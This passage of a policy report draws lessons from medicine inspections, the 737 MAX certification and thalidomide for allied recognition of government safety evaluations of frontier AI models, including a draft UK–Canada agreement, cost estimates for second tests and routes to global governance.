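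An approved method can also miss a harm it wasn't designed to find. In the dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, some scientists complained that regulators gave too much weight to industry studies that followed Good Laboratory Practice but used insensitive tests. Good records of what a laboratory did don't establish that it used a good test.

### EU–US recognition of medicine inspections

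The EU and the United States needed two attempts to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories. They signed an annex on these inspections in 1998 but never fully implemented it, according to *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement I Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) from the FDA, the US medicines regulator. The FDA tried a more practical approach in 2014, when the EU invited FDA staff to observe its audits of national inspectorates.

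These audits used 78 indicators and included factory visits with local inspectors. The FDA then reviewed each country's sample reports, training records and conflict-of-interest rules. All the inspectorates worked under EU law, but the FDA assessed them one by one because each country had some discretion in applying it. The two sides agreed on a new annex in 2017 and began using it that November. The FDA finished assessing the inspectorates for human medicines in July 2019, 21 years after the first annex and about five years after the audits began.

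The FDA also recognised some authorities for only part of their work. According to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, its recognition of Malta's authority excludes sterile medicines, and it accepts Slovakia's inspections only for certain ingredients in medicines taken by mouth. Vaccines were left for later, and the annex excludes advanced treatments such as gene therapies altogether.

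Under the annex (Official Journal of the European Union, *Decision No 1/2017 of 1 March 2017 of the Joint Committee*, 2017), accepting a report means relying on its factual findings. If European inspectors find dirty equipment, the FDA accepts that finding but decides for itself what to do about the factory. Either side can refuse a report for a specific reason, such as inconsistencies in it. Each side can also inspect a factory itself after giving notice, or suspend its recognition of an authority.

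The inspectors' reports contain trade secrets, which the FDA could not share freely until Congress changed the law in 2012. The FDA must still certify that a foreign government can protect these secrets, and obtain its written promise to do so, before sharing them.

The mutual recognition agreement between the US and the EU has reduced duplicate drug inspections. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex to the U.S./EU Mutual Recognition* (Abdoo, 2019) reports that by December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) reports that inspections by European regulators in their own countries replaced about 100 American ones in the 2019 financial year and almost 200 in 2023. The FDA carried out 621 foreign inspections in 2023 and would have had to do nearly a third more without the European ones.

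The agreement helps less in China and India, where the FDA most needs help. The two countries have nearly 40% of the foreign factories that make medicines for the American market, but the FDA has no such agreement with either, partly because of doubts about their capacity to inspect factories. It can use European reports on factories there, but did so fewer than five times in 2023. Those factories often have separate production lines for Europe and the United States, so the European inspector may not have looked at the American line. Regulators would face the same difficulty with a developer that offers different versions of a model in different countries.

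The effect on the safety of medicines is less clear. Abdoo, an FDA official, notes that a National Academies committee found surprisingly little data on how well such agreements work. The number of inspections the FDA avoided shows how much work it saved, but not whether European inspectors caught as many problems as FDA inspectors would have.

### Aviation before the 737 MAX crashes

The country where a manufacturer is based normally certifies a new airliner first. Other countries then "validate" the design by examining the features they consider new or especially important and relying on the first authority for most of the rest. The United States signed an agreement on this with the EU in 2008, after decades of similar arrangements with individual European countries. Few authorities could repeat years of engineering work on every foreign aircraft, and flying became much safer in the decades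 when they relied on one another.

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft from the 1960s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it in March 2017, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, validated it later that month. The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Because EASA relied on the FAA, European passengers were relying partly on Boeing's own checks.

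The 737 MAX had larger engines further forward on the wing, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in those conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly if that sensor failed. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased how far it could move the tail at a time from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The original pilots' manual did not describe MCAS.

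On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The public learned of the estimate only a year later, at a hearing in Congress. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157.

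### The groundings and the joint review

Other countries then stopped waiting for the FAA:

- On 11 March, China was the first to ground the aircraft, and Indonesia followed the same day.
- On 12 March, Singapore and Australia suspended flights, followed by the UK, several EU countries and then EASA for the whole EU. The FAA said that evening that it had no basis for a grounding.
- On 13 March, Canada grounded the aircraft, citing new satellite data that suggested a similarity between the two flights. The United States did so a few hours later, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

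The countries that acted on 11 and 12 March had less evidence than Canada had, and some observers suspected that China, then in a trade dispute with Washington, also had political motives. But grounding a safe aircraft for a week would have cost airlines money, while a third crash could have killed another 150 people. Each authority could weigh those risks for itself because validation left it the power to stop flights in its own airspace.

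The FAA then invited experts from nine other authorities, including those of China, the EU and Brazil, to examine the certification with its own staff and NASA's. The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019) found that Boeing's documents did not present MCAS as a complete system, and that different FAA teams received only fragments of the information. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The review also found signs that Boeing put undue pressure on some employees acting for the FAA.

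Another problem was that the rule for new versions of an old aircraft focused on the parts that had changed. The experts wanted authorities to examine how a change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. Harmonisation had spread this weakness to several authorities, which used similar rules.

Boeing later admitted in a settlement with US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. EASA might have missed the danger even with a fuller review, because Boeing would have supplied much of EASA's information too. If two authorities each have an 80% chance of finding a flaw and work independently, both miss it 4% of the time. If one relies on the other's review instead, they miss it 20% of the time. But a second review adds almost nothing if the manufacturer hides the flaw from both authorities.

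### How reliance on the FAA changed

EASA insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself rather than relying on the FAA. It also reviewed other parts of the aircraft that could affect safety and ran its own flight tests. Canada's authority tested the aircraft too. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, and Canada and EASA followed in January 2021. Both allowed pilots to switch off a distracting false alarm, which the FAA's instructions did not permit. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until 2023.

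The second reviews added about two months to the grounding in Europe and led to a small improvement for pilots. That delay seems short compared with the 20 months the grounding had already lasted, but airlines might object to the same delay for every new aircraft.

Congress also restricted what the FAA could delegate to manufacturers and required them to disclose more about critical systems. EASA said it would examine American designs more closely. Foreign authorities became more selective about when to trust the FAA's work but still accepted most of it. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, EASA adopted the FAA's emergency order at once.

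### Thalidomide and the value of a separate decision

Thalidomide went on sale as a sedative in West Germany in 1957 and in the UK in 1958, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide before companies withdrew it in 1961 and 1962.

An American company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the FDA, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. A report that the drug damaged nerves made her wonder what it might do to a fetus. She still had not approved it when doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to birth defects. The United States had 17 known cases of these defects, mostly because the company had already given doctors samples for trials.

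If the FDA had accepted foreign approvals automatically, many more American children would have been harmed. The case is weaker evidence against careful recognition, because the UK had no official system for approving medicines at the time, so there was no UK evaluation to recognise. Modern agreements on medicines also let each country decide whether to approve a medicine, even when it relies on a partner's inspections, as the National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020) stresses.

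A famous success can also make caution look better than it is. Critics of the FDA later argued that slow approvals had denied Americans useful drugs, such as some heart medicines already on sale in Europe. Patients who die for lack of a drug are harder to identify than children with birth defects. Officials deciding whether to delay an AI model have a similar problem, because they would hear about an attack the model helped with but probably not about one it would have prevented.

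### Stable products

The successful arrangements mostly cover products that change slowly enough to test. A chemical will have the same structure in ten years, and an airliner stays in production for decades. A ten-month security evaluation of Mythos Preview that began in April 2026 would end in February 2027, but Anthropic had released two successors by September 2026.

AISI published its findings on that model far sooner, so testing can keep up with releases even if negotiations about recognising each result can't. Under the medicines agreement, the FDA recognises inspectorates, which change slowly, and then uses their reports on factories, which change all the time. Allies could likewise avoid negotiating over each result by assessing an institute once and relying on its reports about many models.

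Boeing presented the 737 MAX as a new version of a familiar aircraft, but a late change to one piece of software made it far more dangerous. An AI developer might similarly describe a new model as a minor update, even if better tools or a larger token budget let it do much more.

### Agreed test methods

Chemicals regulators agreed on guidelines before they had to accept one another's data, and Common Criteria members accept more of one another's testing when they have a detailed profile for a product. AI testers are at an earlier stage. The Network's guidance doesn't yet cover agents or attempts to break safeguards, so an agreement based on it would miss much of what makes a model dangerous.

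Common test methods may also become unreliable faster for AI than for chemicals, because a developer can train a model on published questions, on purpose or by accident. Allies would have to keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly, while still proving to one another that the old and new tasks measured the same thing.

AI also lacks a settled standard for what counts as safe. The EU and the United States both have legal standards for a well-run medicine factory, but nobody has agreed what success rate in a simulated cyber-attack should stop a model's release. Without such a standard, governments have little basis for recognising one another's approvals. They can still recognise one another's findings, as chemicals regulators do when they accept the same data but reach different decisions.

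### Peer inspection

Regulators generally watched one another work before they relied on the results. The Network's joint exercises give institutes some of this experience, but nobody has used them to certify that an institute is competent. The FDA took about five years to assess 28 inspectorates in an industry with established rules.

The number of assessments also depends on who does them. The Network's ten members would need 90 assessments if each assessed the other nine separately, but only ten if a joint team visited each institute once. The FDA did something in between by joining the EU's existing audits and then adding its own checks.

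Assessors could recognise an institute for some tests and not others, as the FDA did with Malta and Slovakia. AISI might qualify for tests of cyber-attack abilities, and Singapore's institute for tests in several languages. The most dangerous abilities would be the hardest to include because testing them can involve classified information. If allies copied the exception in the Common Criteria too broadly, they would recognise each other's results on ordinary risks but not on cyber-attacks or biological weapons, where a second opinion is most valuable.

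Peers also need to check where the institute's evidence comes from. An ally that accepts a government report based mostly on the developer's own tests is in the same position as EASA was in 2017.

### The right to suspend

The EU and the United States can suspend recognition of an inspectorate, and any country could ground the 737 MAX without waiting for the FAA. Most allies could easily give themselves the first of these rights over frontier models. If a partner's institute lost its best staff or missed a serious danger, they would stop accepting its reports.

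The second right, to take a product off the market, matters more in an emergency. Most of the allied countries lack it under their AI laws, so they could reject a foreign evaluation while the model stayed on sale. The EU could order a developer to withdraw an online model, much as EASA stopped flights, but it would need incident reports early enough to act. Aviation authorities had two crashes to compare within five months, while a company hit by an AI-assisted attack may not know which model the attackers used.

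Neither right helps much once a developer has published a model's weights. Authorities grounded nearly 400 MAX aircraft in three days because they knew who operated each one, but nobody has a record of everyone who holds a copy of published weights.

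## Writing a recognition agreement for frontier AI evaluations

No country appears to have promised to accept another's evaluation of a frontier model. Existing agreements between allies cover shared information, joint research and common standards, so an official drafting a recognition agreement has to write the most important clauses from scratch.

### Existing agreements

The UK and Canada came closest to a recognition agreement in October 2026, when they renewed a partnership from 2024. *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) includes a promise to develop interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". These would let each country recognise good security practices, but not test results. On testing, the two countries agreed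 only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They also agreed to share sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels where appropriate, so they already have a way to handle secrets.

The UK and Australia signed a memorandum in May under which their institutes will share research findings, work on good testing practice and perhaps exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* (2026). Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, so the UK had no Australian results to recognise. An April 2024 memorandum between the UK and the United States provided for at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, as FedScoop's *Department of Commerce announces US, UK AI safety partnership* reported. The governments and companies behind November's Paris declaration agreed to common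 technical standards, according to BetaKit. Such standards would make foreign results easier to accept but wouldn't oblige anyone to accept them.

Australia and Canada published the full text of their *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), so other countries can use it as a template. Each side names its contacts within 30 days, and they write a joint workplan within 180 days. Each pays its own costs, and they settle disputes by talking rather than in court. The memorandum isn't legally binding, and either side can leave with six months' notice. It doesn't authorise sharing classified information, so a recognition agreement copied from it would leave out some of the most serious findings.

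Some countries may rely on AISI without signing an agreement. After AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In November, Andy Burnham opened AISI's expertise to other countries and said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office. A country that reads AISI's reports instead of running its own tests is practising unilateral reliance, perhaps without realising it.

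### What the UK, the United States and the EU can promise

The UK has a voluntary test, the United States has a classified benchmark and the EU has a legal duty, so each can offer its partners something different.

| | Can offer a partner | Cannot easily promise |
|---|---|---|
| UK | AISI's reports | That AISI will get to test a particular model |
| United States | CAISI's findings, and perhaps word that a model crossed the NSA's threshold | The classified tasks behind an NSA result |
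| EU | Analysis based on documents and tests it can demand from developers | To accept a foreign finding in place of its own judgement |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access. A partner that relied on AISI would therefore have had no findings on Mythos 5.1 before its launch. The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that by mid-October AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

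The American centre, CAISI, signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The agreements support testing in classified settings, with evaluators from several agencies. CAISI could write an unclassified summary for allies. The NSA might tell an ally only that a model had crossed its threshold, which would be a useful warning but give the ally little to check.

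Recognition also needs a domestic requirement that the foreign result can satisfy. Neither the UK nor Canada requires a government test before release, so for now "accepting" a foreign evaluation can only mean that the institute doesn't repeat it and ministers treat it as reliable. The clause would matter much more if the UK passed the law that MPs want.

The EU's AI Act doesn't oblige the AI Office to accept a foreign evaluation, but nothing in it seems to stop the office from using one as evidence. Article 39 allows testing bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU to assess high-risk AI systems, but the articles on general-purpose models have no equivalent. A developer could still submit an AISI report as part of the evaluation that Article 55 requires. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that AISI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests could help developers show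 compliance in this way.

Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. LatticeFlow, which sells AI evaluations, notes that the EU's scientific panel has 60 independent experts. Breached.company, a cybersecurity site, questions whether the EU can staff its own testing team, because developers pay several times public-sector salaries. If it can't, the AI Office will need foreign evaluation results even more.

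The AI Office would still have to reach its own conclusion, and a company facing a fine is entitled to see the evidence, so a secret American score could prompt an EU investigation but could hardly justify a penalty. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities" that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. AISI isn't a regulator, so the two sides would need to settle whether it qualifies.

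### A draft agreement

Suppose the UK and Canada decide to recognise each other's evaluations. A short agreement could read:

1. *Scope.* This agreement covers tests of whether a model can help people carry out cyber-attacks or make biological or chemical weapons. It applies to every frontier model that either country's institute tests.
2. *Acceptance.* Each country will treat the other institute's findings of fact as if its own institute had made them. Each will decide for itself how to respond to a serious finding, and will tell the other its decision within five days.
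3. *Testers.* An institute may hire outside testers, but it remains responsible for their work and will name them in its report.
4. *Peer review.* Acceptance begins after each institute has watched the other run a full evaluation. The institutes will repeat this review every year, and within three months of a large budget cut or a change of director.
5. *Secrets.* Each report will have an open part and a secret annex, which cleared staff in the other country may read.
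6. *Updates.* A finding applies to one version of a model, with the tools and safeguards that the report lists.
7. *Time limits.* The testing institute will send its report at least a week before release if it can. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability lapses after six months.
8. *Retesting.* Either institute may repeat any test. Each will repeat at least a tenth of the tasks in every report it relies on.
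9. *Suspension.* Either country may stop accepting findings at once, in whole or in part, by giving its reasons in writing.

### Scope and acceptance

The short list covers dangers that easily cross borders and that AISI has experience testing. A longer list that included manipulation and loss of control would match the EU's code better, but testers have fewer settled methods for those risks, so the partners would be accepting results that neither could explain well. The partners can add a risk once both institutes can measure it.

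The agreement could cover all models above a compute threshold, but that might miss a dangerous model trained with less compute. Covering every model that either institute tests avoids arguments about thresholds. However, a developer can keep a model outside the agreement by refusing both tests, and only a law could prevent that.

The acceptance clause decides how much control each country gives up.

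| What Canada accepts | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Raw results, with records of each attempt | Canada draws its own conclusions | It needs experts to read them, and the records reveal secret tasks |
| A finding, such as "the model can take over a small network without help" | Officials can use it at once | It depends on British testers' judgement |
| A release decision | Canada saves the most work | Canada loses control, and AISI has no such decision to share |

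The draft uses findings because chemicals and medicines regulators have made similar arrangements work. Canada should be able to ask for the raw results when a finding is close to its threshold. Each finding also needs a description of the test conditions. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the settings where they were obtained.

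### Testers and peer review

The partners could accept results only from government staff, or also from private evaluators that meet a common standard. Private evaluators add capacity and specialist skills. CEPA reports that METR, a research institute in Berkeley, specialises in testing whether models can replicate themselves, and that the London start-up Apollo Research focuses on deception. But NPR reported that outside evaluators have no uniform rules, have less power than the companies they assess, and may have conflicts of interest. The draft lets institutes hire private evaluators but makes a government responsible for the results. If the institutes become overloaded, the two countries could jointly license private evaluators.

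Accepting results only from government testers also limits the number of possible partners. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were better prepared in institutions and organisation than in technical evaluation. Many countries could therefore join such an agreement to use results long before they could contribute any.

The easiest form of peer review is to read the other institute's manuals and past reports, but these show what its staff intend to do, not how well they do it. Watching a full evaluation is much more informative and takes a few people several weeks. The institutes could also borrow proficiency testing from medical laboratories, which are sent samples whose contents the organiser knows. An independent team would train a small open-weight model to have a hidden dangerous ability and give it to both institutes without saying what to look for.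 An institute that missed the ability could still be good at other tests, but its partner would know which of its results to treat with caution.

The draft requires annual reviews because institutes change quickly. Chris Fall resigned as head of CAISI in July 2026, three months into the job, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget. A partner should ask which risks CAISI has enough staff to test, though its smaller budget doesn't make its findings wrong.

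### Secrets

An agreement limited to unclassified reports would be the easiest to sign, and every official could read every result, but it would leave out details such as which steps of a weapons recipe a model got right. If the countries shared everything, more people could leak the information, and developers might give the institutes less. *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that CAISI often receives models with reduced or missing safeguards. A report on such a model could help someone attack the public version.

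Under the draft's compromise, the open part states the finding and the test conditions, and the annex contains the evidence. Canada and the UK can probably share the annex through their Five Eyes channels. Partners without such channels could send one cleared expert to read the annex in London and confirm that the open part is a fair summary. Sharing the developer's trade secrets requires separate permission, which AISI could write into its testing agreements so that it doesn't have to ask each time.

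### Updates and time limits

A workable rule for updates is to list the changes that need a fresh check: new weights, new tools, a much larger token budget or weaker safeguards. After any of these, the institute would rerun a short set of automated tasks and do a full test only if the scores had moved. The strictest rule, voiding the finding after any change to the model, would leave few findings in force because developers change online models so often. Letting the developer decide which changes matter would make the partners rely on the company's judgement, as the FAA relied on Boeing's.

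A recognition agreement should put a time limit on reassuring findings but let worrying ones stand until somebody shows that the developer has fixed the problem. If AISI shows that a model can take over a network, that remains true of that version, but a failed attempt to make it do so becomes less reliable as evidence of safety as attackers discover better prompts and tools. AISI wrote in November that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

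The six-month limit is a guess. A shorter limit would force AISI to keep retesting old models when it should be testing new ones, while a one-year limit would let countries rely on a test of safeguards that attackers had long since learned to bypass.

### Retesting and suspension

Repeating a random tenth of the tasks in British tests should show whether the British and Canadian institutes get similar results, though with few tasks it will reveal only large differences. Developers would save nothing if Canada repeated every test, and repeating a test only when Canada has a specific doubt would miss the errors that nobody suspected.

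Canada can't retest a model without access to it, and the UK has no right to share a developer's model. Both institutes would need the developer's consent, preferably in the testing agreements they sign before seeing the model. A host government could still object. The retesting clause is therefore weaker than its wording suggests unless the largest developers agree to it.

The draft lets either country suspend its acceptance of the other's findings immediately, while their institutes continue to share information. A country could also suspend only one category of findings, such as cyber tests. The six months' notice in the Australia–Canada memorandum suits a research partnership because it protects joint projects, but it is much too slow if a partner's institute has just missed a serious danger.

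If each side bears its own costs, the UK will pay for most of the testing and Canada will get most of the savings. In return, Canada could pay a fee for each report, lend AISI some staff or take over an area such as testing in French. Lending staff seems best, because it also trains the people Canada would need if the agreement ended.

### The cost of relying on one tester

In the aviation example, a second independent review cut the chance of missing a flaw from 20% to 4%. A second AI evaluation would probably help less, because the two evaluators' errors will be correlated. If each evaluator misses a flaw with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss it is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, that is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16, or 8.8%.

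Evaluators' errors become more alike when they use the same tasks, software or information from the developer. Some evaluators already share software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI publishes its testing platform, Inspect, and that non-profits around the world have adopted its tools.

Each additional evaluator helps less than the one before. Under the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of shared errors, adding a third evaluator would cut the chance that all of them miss the flaw from 8.8% to about 5%. Allies therefore have good reason to maintain a second strong evaluator, and perhaps a third, but much less reason to build ten.

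To compare the benefit with the cost, an official needs a price for a test. AISI's budget is about $80 million a year if it is eight times the American centre's. CEPA counts more than 30 frontier models that AISI has evaluated since late 2023, or over ten a year. If AISI did nothing else, each evaluation would cost around $8 million. The real figure is surely lower, because AISI also does a lot of research. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous flaw and that someone always acts on the finding. With ρ = 0.3, the second test catches an extra flaw in 1.12% of models. At $8 million, it pays for itself if a missed flaw would do at least $714 million of damage ($8 million divided by 0.0112).

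| Change to the example | Damage at which the second test pays |
|---|---|
| None | $714 million |
| The two testers' errors are unrelated | $500 million |
| Their errors have a correlation of 0.9 | $5 billion |
| Someone acts on only half of the findings | $1.4 billion |
| The second test starts after the first, and the delay costs the developer $20 million | $2.5 billion |
| A partial retest costs $1 million and catches half as many extra flaws | $179 million |
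| Half of all models have a dangerous flaw | $143 million |

A second test is much better value if it starts on the same day as the first than if it makes the developer wait. The partial retest gives the most benefit per dollar, which is the main argument for the draft's rule of retesting one task in ten. Full duplication makes sense for the few models that could cause a catastrophe, since an engineered pandemic would do far more than $5 billion of damage. For most other models, relying on the first test and adding spot checks is probably enough.

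### Flaws that a government tester found

The 20% and the 0.3 are assumptions, but outside testers do find flaws that developers miss. The clearest case is GPT-5, in which AISI found weaknesses after OpenAI had built and tested its own safeguards. OpenAI also reported in 2025 that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CEPA says AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

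These cases compare a government with a developer. No public record seems to show how many flaws one government's testers missed and another's found, and an ally needs that number to decide whether to run its own test. The partners could estimate it with capture–recapture, which biologists use to count fish. Suppose AISI finds 12 flaws in a model, Canada's institute finds 10 without seeing AISI's list, and 6 are on both lists. AISI found 6 of Canada's 10, so it probably finds about 60% of all flaws, and its 12 suggest a total of about 20. The institutes have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. If both tend to miss the same kinds of flaw, the true total is higher.

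Finding a flaw helps only if someone then fixes it or holds the model back. OpenAI chose to fix the GPT-5 flaws, but AISI could not have forced it to, and a Canadian finding would not have changed that. A British finding might have more effect in Brussels than in London, because the European Commission can restrict a model. In July, two members of Congress introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the US government suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as Transformer reported. Until more allies have such powers, the draft at least requires each government to state its decision within five days.

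### Signs that an agreement is failing

Stale results are the easiest problem to detect. For each finding it relies on, Canada can record the age of the test and check whether the version on sale still matches the one AISI tested. If most of the findings are older than the same developer's newest model, Canada is relying on outdated results.

Developers may also take their models to the institute with the easiest tests. Suppose AISI reports serious flaws in 30% of the models it tests and Canada's institute in 10%, and developers increasingly choose Canada. Canada's tests may be weaker, or AISI may be testing more capable models. The repeated tasks can distinguish between these explanations because both institutes run them on the same model. If Canada's tests are weaker, the governments should choose which institute tests each model.

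Sometimes the official who receives a finding can't understand it. A British report might give a score and explain it in an annex that nobody in the Canadian ministry has clearance to read. Before the agreement takes effect, the partners could give an old report to an official who took no part in the talks and ask them what the model can do, under what conditions, and how sure the testers are. If the official can't answer, the report needs rewriting.

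The partners should also worry if they never question each other's findings. For example, if Canada has accepted every British finding for two years without asking a question, its staff have probably stopped reading the reports.

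## How allied rules affect global governance

When AISI found weaknesses in GPT-5 and OpenAI fixed them before the launch, people in Lagos and London both got the safer model. Allied rules can spread in three ways to countries that had no part in making them. Companies may apply one market's strict rule everywhere, allies may open their markets only to countries that meet a standard, or a text that a few governments wrote may become a treaty.

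### One strict rule for every market

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread through companies that find it easier to follow them everywhere. She gave five conditions for it:

- The market is too big for companies to leave.
- Its regulators can enforce the rule.
- The rule is stricter than other countries' rules.
- It protects something that can't easily move, such as consumers, so a company can't escape by relocating.
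- A separate version for each market would be difficult or expensive to make.

The EU has a large market and strict rules for frontier models, though its enforcement is still untested. Whether a company makes a separate version for Europe depends on what each rule requires. A developer can't protect a model's weights from theft only in Europe, and if it tests the model's knowledge of pathogens for the EU, the results also apply to the same model sold in Brazil. But it can easily limit a filter, a privacy setting or a launch date to Europe.

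Suppose a separate European version costs a company €50 million a year to maintain. Using the European filter everywhere would lose the company some sales, because the filter also blocks some harmless requests. If the loss would be €30 million, the company will use the filter everywhere, but if it would be €200 million, the company will maintain a separate version for Europe.

Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread in this way, particularly through large American companies. It is hard to tell whether that prediction was right for frontier models. The leading developers now have safety frameworks, as the EU code requires, and these cover their models wherever they are sold. But many of the developers promised such frameworks in Seoul in 2024, before the EU's duties applied, and California now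 requires them too. The delayed launches in Europe show that companies will treat the EU separately when that is cheaper. A rule is therefore more likely to spread if it applies to the model itself rather than the service around it.

### Market access for countries that meet a standard

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) proposed a more deliberate method, jurisdictional certification, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international organisation would certify countries and leave the regulation of companies to each government:

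1. Member countries agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and enforces them.
3. Members ban imports of products that rely on AI from countries without a certificate.
4. Members can also refuse to sell those countries the chips needed to train advanced models.

Aviation works in a similar way. A UN agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and other countries can restrict flights by airlines whose regulator falls short. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, says the international bodies on banking and money laundering worked because countries faced real consequences if they didn't comply. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," he said, according to TechCentral, a South African technology site.

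Certification works only if outsiders value access to the members' combined market more than the freedom to ignore the standard. Officials must also be able to tell which products rely on uncertified AI. That would be difficult, because a program someone wrote with help from an uncertified model looks like any other program.

A bigger problem for today's allies is that the United States, which makes most of the models, has to be a member. If the EU, the UK and Canada made compulsory testing before release their standard, the United States would fail it. They would then have to block the American models that their own hospitals and banks use, so their threat to block models wouldn't be credible.

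Nobody has tried certification for AI, but French President Emmanuel Macron has suggested something similar. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, he argued in a video message to a UN summit in Barbados that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Declaration. France can't impose this alone, because the EU sets its trade policy. The EU would also have to be willing to shut out Google and Meta, which did not sign the declaration in November.

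### From a small group's text to a treaty

The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, is probably the best precedent for a treaty that starts small. More than 75 countries have joined, including the United States and Japan. The text was precise enough for governments to turn it into criminal law, and members could get electronic evidence from one another more quickly.

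The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime spread a common rule well beyond Europe. However, India stayed out, partly because it had taken no part in the drafting, and Russia promoted a separate UN convention. The General Assembly adopted that convention in 2024, so there are now two treaties.

There is better evidence that ideas for regulating frontier AI spread between national laws than that they lead to a treaty. California and New York now require the safety frameworks that companies first promised in Seoul. This suggests that a short allied text can influence legislators, though California might have chosen the same rule anyway. To become a treaty, such a text would need duties specific enough to enforce, a way for new members to help revise it, and some benefit for countries that join.

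### The Call for Control and the American refusal

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the widest of the 2026 texts on 21 September. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it at the launch, according to the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories included Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore, and also Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. They made three requests:

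- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

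Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the Call is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. The leaders addressed their request for mandatory testing to companies and did not specify who would make it mandatory.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison works better for training than for release. Inspectors could visit a large data centre much as they visit an enrichment plant, but anyone can copy a released model file, whereas uranium is hard to obtain.

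AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said the EU and the US government could act immediately by enforcing existing laws and holding developers liable, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. This is a fair criticism of the European Commission, which signed the Call and can already order a model off the market. It applies less to Kenya or Singapore, which have little power over an American developer. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he supported the Call because the risks cross borders.

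President Trump rejected the whole approach at the UN General Assembly that week. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States opposed any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme to control for the artificial intelligence". He repeated his opposition to global rules at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

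At the Barbados summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres still asked member states to agree by next year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade the US government.

### The Paris Declaration

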